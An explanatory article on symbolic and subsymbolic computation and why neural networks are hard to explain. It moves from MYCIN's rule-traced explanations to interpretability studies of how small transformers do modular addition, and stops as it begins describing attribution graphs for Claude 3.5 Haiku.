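# Subsymbolic computation, stepwise reasoning and the opacity of neural networks

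## What is the difference between symbolic and subsymbolic computation?

Symbolic computation applies explicit rules to discrete symbols that each stand for a familiar concept, such as a customer, a debt or a disease. Subsymbolic computation works with many numbers at once. Each number stands for something finer than a familiar concept, and none determines the result alone. Tax software and computer algebra are symbolic, while the neural networks behind chatbots and image recognition are subsymbolic.

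Symbolic methods dominated artificial intelligence research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, and neural networks dominate it now. People who ask why a neural network refused a loan or flagged a scan often hear that nobody can explain the decision, because the network does not reason in steps. Whether that reason is correct depends on what symbolic and subsymbolic computation are, and on some other distinctions that are often grouped with this one.

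### Symbols and rules

The classic account of symbolic computing is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). It defines a physical symbol system. The system's symbols are physical patterns, which combine into expressions roughly as words combine into sentences. Its processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so its collection of expressions changes over time. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the machine can interpret these expressions by carrying out the processes, which is how a stored program runs.

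Symbolic computation grew out of formal logic, which had turned proof into what Newell and Simon called a "symbol game", in which tokens are moved by rules that depend only on their form. For example, a rule of inference permits anyone who has the expressions "if p then q" and "p" to write down "q", whatever p and q mean. If p is "the applicant has a steady income" and q is "the loan should be approved", the rule yields the conclusion that the loan should be approved. If the two starting expressions are true, "q" must be true as well. A long inference is a series of such steps, and a person can check any step without understanding the rest.

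The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that science and law put their knowledge into sentences because many people can then access it, reliably check whether a conclusion follows, and apply the rules even as novices. Newell and Simon took a similar view of software, writing that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes" because designers can open them and relate structure to behaviour.

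Newell and Simon also proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, a much bolder claim that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They presented it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. They wrote that any generally intelligent system would prove *upon analysis* to be a symbol system. Neural networks, which seem to contradict the word "necessary", could therefore still fit the hypothesis if analysis found symbols at work inside them.

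### A loan decided by rule and by score

Suppose a bank records three facts about each applicant: a steady income (a), a missed payment in the past year (b) and a guarantor (c). One clerk works from a rule: if a, approve; otherwise refuse. Another clerk adds up points. Each fact counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the clerk computes

score = 2a − 3b + 1.5c

and approves when the score is above zero.

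| Facts that hold | Score | Verdict by score | Verdict by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| a | 2 | approve | approve |
| b | −3 | refuse | refuse |
| c | 1.5 | approve | refuse |
| a, b | −1 | refuse | approve |
| a, c | 3.5 | approve | approve |
| b, c | −1.5 | refuse | refuse |
| a, b, c | 0.5 | approve | approve |

Fact a alone leads to approval under both methods. Adding b lowers the score to −1, which means refusal, and adding c as well raises it to 0.5, which means approval. Under the rule, b and c make no difference once a holds.

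Smolensky put the contrast in terms of constraints. A hard constraint can be applied by itself, and it has the same consequences whatever other rules exist. A soft constraint is a weighted influence that favours a conclusion and that other influences can override, so "soft constraints have no implications singly" and only the whole set has any. A new soft constraint can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion, whereas in classical logic extra premises never remove one. If the bank adds a second rule, "if b, refuse", an applicant with both a and b gets two contradictory verdicts, and somebody has to decide which rule prevails. The points clerk never faces a contradiction, but changing one weight may flip verdicts anywhere in the table.

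The score is still easy to understand. Three facts give only eight cases, so a reader can turn the table into a rule: approve if a and c both hold, or if one of them holds and b does not. This rule always gives the same verdict as the score. Forty yes-or-no facts would give more than a trillion cases, too many for anyone to find a rule by listing them. Even then, the bank could tell a refused applicant that the missed payment lowered their score by three points, because it does so for every applicant. A real neural network has no such fixed deduction for each fact, so the bank could not give even this explanation.

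### From one neuron to a network

The points clerk does the same calculation as a single artificial neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In the clerk's case, the function tests whether the sum is above zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

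A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier one as its input. The layers between input and output are called hidden. They are useful only because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum. Without that function, hidden layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Depth lets a network compute functions that a single neuron cannot. Suppose the bank wants to approve applicants who have exactly one of two facts in their favour, and to refuse those with both or neither. If a single neuron's score is at or below zero when neither fact is true, and above zero when either is true alone, then it is higher still when both are true, so the neuron wrongly approves applicants with both. The University of Washington lecture *Neural Networks* solves this problem with three neurons. One responds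 to the first fact without the second, another responds to the second without the first, and the third responds if either of those two neurons is active. In this network a fact is not worth a fixed number of points, because whether it helps or hurts an applicant depends on whether the other fact is also true.

A large network gets its weights from training rather than from a person writing them by hand. The usual method is gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Early in training, the loan score might have a weight of only −1 on the missed payment. An applicant with a steady income and a missed payment then scores 2 − 1 = 1, gets the loan and defaults. If the target for a defaulter is −1, the squared error is 4. The slope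 of the error is 4 for the weight on a, 4 for the weight on b, and 0 for the weight on c, which did not affect this score. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope gives 1.6 for a and −1.4 for b. The same applicant would now score 0.2, and the error would be 1.44.

The correction changed both weights by the same amount, although the missed payment may well have been the better warning. Only further examples, such as applicants with steady incomes who repaid, will raise the weight on input a again. A finished weight is a compromise across all the training data, and as Smolensky pointed out, the right strength for one connection typically depends on all the others. In a deep network, a procedure called backpropagation computes the slopes, working from the output layer back towards the input. It needs functions with usable slopes, so in practice networks use smoother curves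 instead of the abrupt above-zero test.

Training also determines what the hidden neurons respond to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of a network that processes images might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these patterns, which the report calls features, without a programmer specifying them.

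A language model is a large network of this sort that predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the network computes a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots produce all their text this way. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a recent model with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 131,084 tokens, so the network computes that many probabilities for each new token. According to Jurafsky and Martin, current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of trained numbers. The input and output are text, and therefore symbols, but the layers in between hold only activations.

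### Below the level of concepts

Every number in the loan score stands for something a bank employee has a word for. The weight of −3, for example, applies only to missed payments. By Smolensky's definition, the points clerk therefore uses soft constraints but still works at the level of concepts. In subsymbolic computation, the numbers stand for *constituents* of the things people have words for. Smolensky called these constituents subsymbols and identified them with the activations of individual neurons. On this account, a concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many such patterns. This is usually called distributed representation.

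Smolensky illustrated this with a cup of coffee. In his example, neurons respond to a hot liquid, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid touching porcelain, an upright container with a handle, and a burnt smell. He admitted that these features are still too much like ordinary concepts, but they make the point. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that, in a sense, represents coffee. But this pattern includes brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee as found in cups. Starting from a can of coffee or a coffee tree would leave a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough for the network to treat them alike in many respects, but no single pattern is the symbol for coffee in every context, as the word "coffee" is in every sentence. In his later essay *Cognition* (2012), Smolensky added that changing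 the numbers in the pattern for coffee can produce the pattern for a scone, though no single number along the way means "cream".

Symbolic and subsymbolic computation differ in the meaning of the items that their rules operate on. A neural network can therefore be subsymbolic even though it runs on an ordinary digital computer, which follows explicit instructions one after another. Smolensky agreed that the two kinds of machine can simulate each other, but argued that this doesn't settle whether neural networks are symbolic. The program that simulates a network does contain symbols, but they refer to things like the fifth activation value, not to coffee.

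Symbolic programs are easier to inspect and amend than neural networks. They keep their memory in addressable storage, as *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, so an auditor can look up a rule about missed payments and delete it. A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, and the same weights serve many purposes.

Smolensky's central hypothesis was that a complete, formal and precise description of human intuitive thinking is generally feasible only at the level of the small numbers. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate, but he still thought they had value. A network he had helped build to answer questions about an electric circuit behaved, under good conditions, as though the laws of physics were written inside it. His hypothesis therefore leaves room for inexact explanations of a network in familiar terms.

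### Symbolic, logical and causal are different things

Writers on AI often treat three separate contrasts as one: symbols versus networks, logic versus statistics, and causes versus correlations.

Whether a computation is symbolic depends on what its elements stand for. Whether it is logical or statistical depends on what supports the conclusion. A logical inference guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, while a statistical one makes a conclusion probable in the light of data. A system can therefore use numbers, or be a network, and still be symbolic. Designers of symbolic programs have attached numerical strengths to their rules, and the loan score, if a bank fitted it to past repayments, would be statistical even though every term in it is an ordinary concept. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who devised the first artificial neurons in 1943, conceived of their networks as a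 type of logical system, as *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out. Smolensky counted such a network as symbolic if each neuron stands for a whole proposition, since the network is then only another notation for a logical formula.

A system's good performance does not show whether its computation is symbolic or subsymbolic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that subsymbolic networks now also produce the behaviours psychologists once took as evidence for symbols in the human mind. It leaves open the possibility that the networks do so by implementing symbolic systems internally.

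Whether knowledge is written as rules or stored in weights does not determine whether it is causal or correlational. Correlational knowledge describes what tends to occur together, while causal knowledge lets someone predict what would happen if they intervened to set a variable. "If the barometer falls, expect rain" is a valid symbolic rule and can form a step in a logical argument, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Similarly, the bank's rule and its score may each predict defaults well without containing any information about whether a guarantor *makes* people repay. An engineer's equations for a bridge are purely numerical, yet they do support predictions about interventions.

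### From subsymbolic computation to opacity

The familiar argument conflates all of these. According to this argument, a symbolic program reaches its conclusion through statements that a person can read and check one at a time. A neural network has no such statements, because it combines a vast number of learned values at once, and no single value means anything. Those values encode correlations learned in training, so the network cannot provide causal reasons either. The conclusion is that even experts who inspect the network cannot say why it gave a particular output for a given input, and its users cannot get a real explanation. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) summarizes the middle of the argument by describing concepts in a network as "distributed opaquely across billions of parameters".

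Walid Saba, an AI researcher, has tried to prove a version of this. Saba's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a post on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, treats explanation as inference in reverse, retracing the steps from the output to the inputs. Saba argues that explanation requires meaning, and that meaning requires being able to take a composed whole apart again. Saba concludes that no neural network is explainable, because infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have given a neuron an activation of, for example, 0.87, so the steps can't be retraced.

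The arithmetic is right, but it does not distinguish subsymbolic from symbolic computation, because a symbolic program that adds 5 and 2 and keeps only the 7 cannot recover the 5 and the 2 either. Symbolic programs can retrace their steps because they keep a "semantic map" of the computation, as Saba calls it in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*. The operator of a network can also keep a complete record by copying every input, weight and activation, but that record is enormous and its entries are not about income or missed payments. Another post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog accordingly rejects the phrase "black box" and calls deep learning a number-crunching white box, whose results people cannot fit into their familiar concepts.

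## How does a program that reasons in steps explain its conclusions?

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, meaning a symbolic program whose rules come from human specialists. A physician answered questions about a patient at a terminal, and the program printed a list of likely bacteria with a recommended drug and dose. The physician could also ask why the program needed a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion.

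### One rule, with its numbers

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Each one was a short piece of code that the program could also translate into English. A typical rule, from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, runs roughly like this:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).

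Gram-negative is one of two results of a dye test used to classify bacteria. Aerobic organisms grow in oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain). Like the loan score, the rule combines soft constraints with familiar concepts.

In Shortliffe's example, MYCIN assigns certainty 1.0 to the organism being gram-negative, 0.8 to its being rod-shaped and 0.6 to its being aerobic. The program takes the lowest value, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor, 0.8, to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.5, the program combines the two values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), so that each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Here the result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The program treats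 a conclusion at 0.2 or below as unknown.

At first, a single rule against a conclusion in MYCIN could undo the effect of many rules supporting it. The program combined the evidence on each side into a total and subtracted the opposing total from the supporting one. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but one opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, which counted as unknown. Around 1977 the team began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, so the same evidence gave 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

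The exact factors mattered less than this suggests. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes an experiment in which two members of the group, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, a third, two thirds and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the recommended drugs changed in only one. With just 0, a half and 1, nine lists changed and three patients would have received different drugs. The drugs probably changed less often than the lists because one drug often works against several organisms.

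### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN works backward from a goal to the facts needed to establish it, a procedure called backward chaining. Every consultation begins with a rule whose first condition is that the patient has an organism requiring therapy. To check this condition, the program looks up the rules that could establish it and finds one under which organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. It must then establish whether the disease is significant, and under another rule it probably is if the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can determine where a sample came from, so the program prompts the physician for this information.

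The program assembles its chain of reasoning for each patient as it runs, by searching for rules whose conclusions bear on the current goal. For laboratory results, it prompts the physician first and uses its rules only if the physician does not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries its rules first. If neither source can determine whether a rule's condition holds, the program skips that rule and tries others.

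### What the program answered to WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY instead of answering, and the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and then gave the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician typed WHY again, the program gave the next goal up, identifying the organism, and the rule connecting category to identity.

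The physician then typed HOW and the number of the line about oxygen. The program cited Rule 027, which had supported that conclusion with a certainty of 0.8. For the line about the gram stain, the program answered "You said so" and cited question 11.

The program explains its conclusions using its trace, the record of the rules it applied to reach them. MYCIN stores the trace as a tree of goals. Under each goal, it records the question it asked or the rules it tried, and why any rule failed. When a rule needs a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal one level down. The program moves up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The trace also lets the program explain why it did not reach other conclusions. When a physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that the relevant rule requires a spherical organism, and this one was a rod.

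Such explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what produced the output, because the program prints the same rules that it ran. However, the explanation routines do not read the code that selects rules. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so changing one without the other could have made some explanations wrong.

### How good the advice was

A faithful explanation can still accompany bad advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with physicians. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions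 then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
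| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, with 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50. With only ten cases, a lead that small shows only that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority of acceptable ratings, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs. The evaluators saw only prescriptions, so their ratings are not evidence of how good MYCIN's explanations were.

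### A correct rule without its reason

Clancey tested the explanations differently, by trying to teach medical students with them. A tutoring program called GUIDON taught MYCIN's rules, but the rules explained surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, gives this example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

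MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children is correct, because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. But MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth, so a physician who asked why the patient's age mattered could get the rule but not the reason for it.

This limits what the program can do as well as what it can teach. A physician who knows that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth will break it if an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it. MYCIN cannot weigh that trade-off. Clancey also describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the inland valley where patients normally catch it. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the coast. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can explain these cases, but a rule based on travel to the valley would miss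 them.

Other reasons are missing too. The rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17. The program treats this as one more condition, but the check is there to avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN also asks about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule has a lower number than the other. A student watching the program cannot tell which parts of its behaviour reflect medical thinking and which reflect the order in which somebody typed in the rules.

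The certainty factors also reflect reasons that the trace does not show. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the rule for burn patients gives extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The trace shows only a single number, so a reader can't tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, so the definition can't explain what a factor of 0.48 means either. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

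Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or could offer only slow and tentative reasons. The steps between the drug and its effect on teeth are the same for every child, so nobody needs to go through them at the bedside. A memorable reason can also be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful for diagnosis.

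### Derivation and justification

A derivation shows which rules a program applied to which facts, but not why those rules hold, which is a matter of justification. If the bank from the earlier example refuses everyone with a missed payment, it can give a refused applicant the complete derivation in one line. Justifying the rule would require showing that missed payments predict defaults, and the bank's program can run without any information about that. Even a machine-checked proof derives its theorem from axioms that it does not justify.

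A program that applies explicit rules can easily keep its derivations, because it only has to record what it does. Justifications are extra knowledge that someone has to supply, and they have no natural end. Clancey justified the advice not to give tetracycline in three steps: growing bone takes up the drug, the teeth discolour, and this is an undesirable change to the body. Each step could be expanded into further ones, down to the chemistry of bonding. Clancey suggested that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know, such as "this drug would harm the body".

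To try out the idea, Clancey's group wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their resistance to infection is low.

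NEOMYCIN, a rebuilt version of MYCIN, separated medical facts from strategy. One of its strategic rules is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease, if there are any, and a separate classification lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The program can therefore explain why it asks a question by giving the general plan behind it, which a student can apply to other diseases. However, NEOMYCIN still lacked the kind of justification that was missing from the tetracycline rule. Clancey compared it with several other expert systems, and none of them stored the causal models or statistical studies that justified their rules.

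William Swartout's program XPLAIN (1983) addressed that gap by generating an advice program from a model of causal facts and a set of general principles for acting on them. Swartout did not have to write the advice program by hand and add reasons later, because XPLAIN recorded how each part followed from the facts and principles. It could then justify a rule by showing how the rule was derived. Its main example was a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If a physician asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, it could answer that high calcium, like too much digitalis, can bring on a dangerous heart rhythm. People still supplied the causal facts, which XPLAIN took as given.

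In the 1970s the group regarded the justifications that people write for a rule after the fact as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead calls them "post-hoc design rationales". They help a later reader see why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but they do not prove it correct.

### Why such programs were hard to build

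Turning an expert's knowledge into a program's rules became a separate job, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls knowledge engineering. Usually a physician stated a rule in English and a programmer translated it into code. Each rule was in principle a self-contained piece of knowledge, and van Melle lists the ease of adding and deleting rules among the design's strengths.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints messages from 1976 in which the team raised problems with the rules and their factors. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors of 0.2 or less, so that several weak signs could together push a conclusion past the 0.2 threshold. Clancey objected that in this range a small change to one factor could determine whether other rules ran, so the rules were no longer independent. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add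 a meningitis rule without making Yu's system worse, and expected East Coast specialists to disagree with Stanford's numbers.

Missing justifications made the rules harder to change. Converting MYCIN to NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what the rules were for. Some terms had also changed meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. MYCIN could run correctly on vague terms like this, but the next person to edit the rules had to guess what the terms meant.

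A rule-based program can grow only as fast as people can put their knowledge into words, and MYCIN's physicians could often state a rule without being able to defend it. People cannot state the rules they use to recognize a face or a spoken word, and a rule set that covered every case might be too large for anyone to follow. Gradient descent avoids this limit because it works from examples instead of stated rules, which is a large part of why learned systems replaced expert systems. But NEOMYCIN's designers could ask the people who wrote a puzzling rule what they had meant by it, and nobody can be asked about a trained weight because no person chose its value.

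## How does a neural network reach an answer without such steps?

Researchers can trace a trained network's activations as it produces an answer. They have learned most from small problems in physics and arithmetic, where the method people are taught is familiar and easy to compare with the network's.

### A circuit problem

Suppose a battery drives a current through two resistors in series, and someone increases the second resistance. A physics student works out the effects in order. The total resistance has risen, so the current falls. With less current, the voltage across the unchanged first resistor falls. The two voltages must still add up to the battery's, so the voltage across the second resistor rises.

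The circuit network that Smolensky and his colleague Mary Riley built in the 1980s answers questions like this about one simple circuit. Some of its neurons represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The others, which Smolensky calls knowledge atoms, each stand for one physically possible combination of changes, such as the current and first voltage going down while the first resistance stays the same. The network represents Ohm's law, that voltage equals current times resistance, only as the set of atoms whose combinations obey it, and contains no formula for the law.

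The connections run in both directions. A partial match activates an atom, and the active atom pushes the remaining quantities towards the values that complete its combination. The question fixes some quantities, and the network fills in the others. Its neurons update their values hundreds of times, partly at random, with the randomness gradually falling to zero. The network drifts towards the state that best fits all the soft constraints together, which Smolensky calls the state with the most harmony.

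The two-resistor problem is small enough to solve this way by hand. It has three unknowns (the current and the two voltages), and each can rise, fall or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations. Ohm's law at the first resistor requires the current and the first voltage to change in the same direction. Because the battery is unchanged, the two voltages must change in opposite directions or not at all. Only three combinations meet both conditions:

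- nothing changes;
- the current and the first voltage rise, and the second voltage falls;
- the current and the first voltage fall, and the second voltage rises.

The second resistor's resistance has gone up, so the voltage across it must rise unless the current falls. Only the last combination also satisfies this condition. Applying the three laws in any order, or all at once, gives the same answer.

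An observer can nevertheless describe the network as reasoning in sequence. Smolensky calls each update of a neuron a microdecision. Over many microdecisions, whole parts of the network settle on a portion of the answer, for example that the current falls. These portions are settled in essentially the same order as a symbolic program would reach them by reasoning forward from the given facts, although no part of the network controls the order. This is probably because the first voltage cannot settle until the current does, since a rise in both fits Ohm's law as well as a fall in both.

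If the question has exactly one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it provably finds that answer, so the laws of physics predict its output perfectly. Under other conditions, the stepwise description is no longer accurate. If the question wrongly states that the current rose as well, classical logic allows any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. The network instead settles on a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, and it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". Given too few facts, it settles on one of several equally good answers, where a rule-based program might deduce nothing. As the network is given less time, the chance of a wrong answer grows gradually.

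Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, compared the subsymbolic and stepwise descriptions to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is a good approximation under the right conditions, and physicists can explain why. On this view, a stepwise description is accurate when a person consciously follows memorized rules, because people can follow only one instruction at a time. It is a rougher approximation of intuitive judgement, which the circuit network was meant to model.

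Riley and Smolensky knew which laws their network contained because they set its connections by hand, but researchers have to work out which laws a trained network contains.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a very small trained network adds. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, with layers of ordinary neurons, which work on each position separately. This one had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons.

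The network's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those but got most other pairs wrong until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the other pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

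The network treats each number as a position on a circle. On a clock face, 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock, and nobody needs to subtract 12, because going past the top does it automatically. A circle with 113 positions does the same for addition modulo 113. The network does not store the angle itself. It stores the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

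cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. Five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine of the sum = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

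The network then uses this point to score every possible answer at once, and outputs the one with the highest score. If s is the angle of the sum and c the angle of a possible answer, the network computes the score as cos s cos c + sin s sin c. This equals cos(s − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles match.

One circle leaves little room for error. On the clock, 2 and 4 each score 0.87 against 1 for the correct answer, and on a circle of 113 numbers the neighbours would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles with different spacings and adding up the scores. On a second clock where each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, the neighbours of the right answer are almost opposite it:

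| Possible answer to 10 + 5 | Score, 30° per hour | Score, 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each of its immediate neighbours about −2.

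The identity for the cosine is visible in the network's activations. For the circle with a spacing of 14, the researchers found the product of the cosines at a strength of 44.6 and the product of the sines at −43.6, close to the equal and opposite strengths the identity requires. They also tested their account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made the network's errors much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its measured error by 70%. An account that only resembled the network's method would be unlikely to pass both tests.

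Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. The circles developed gradually while it was still getting unseen pairs wrong. Training penalized large weights, and the circle method needs smaller weights than memorized answers, so the penalty eventually removed the memorized answers.

This network does go through stages. It turns numbers into points, combines the points, and scores the possible answers. A mathematician can check each stage, though none is "subtract 113". But finding the stages took what Nanda and colleagues called "significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network has only one layer of neurons.

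### The same task, a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use another method. The method above, which they call the clock, has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention layers can do. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network instead learned to average the two points, a method they call the pizza.

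On a clock face, 1 and 2 are at 30 and 60 degrees, so the point halfway between them is at 45 degrees. The point halfway between 10 and 5 is at 225 degrees, directly opposite, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 3 on a clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The areas closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

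Unlike the clock, the pizza has trouble adding numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. With 12 numbers on the circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

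This weakness also helps to identify which method a network uses. A pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while a clock network's score does not depend on the distance between them. For one circle of a pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies this variety, while noting earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits.

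Two networks can therefore learn from the same examples and give the same answers, but reach them by different methods. An observer could not determine which method a network uses from its training data or a perfect test score.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small, cheap model in Anthropic's range, released in October 2024, does it.

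They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Because each neuron helps represent many different things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It had 30 million units. Only a small number were active at any moment, and each ideally responded to one recognizable feature of the text.

An attribution graph shows how these features produced one output for one prompt. Each active feature is a point in the graph, and other points represent the part of the model's activity that the substitute fails to reproduce. Each arrow between two features has a number, which is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of its connection to the later one. The numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each earlier feature contributed. The researchers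 delete the minor points and arrows, then group and label the remaining features by hand.

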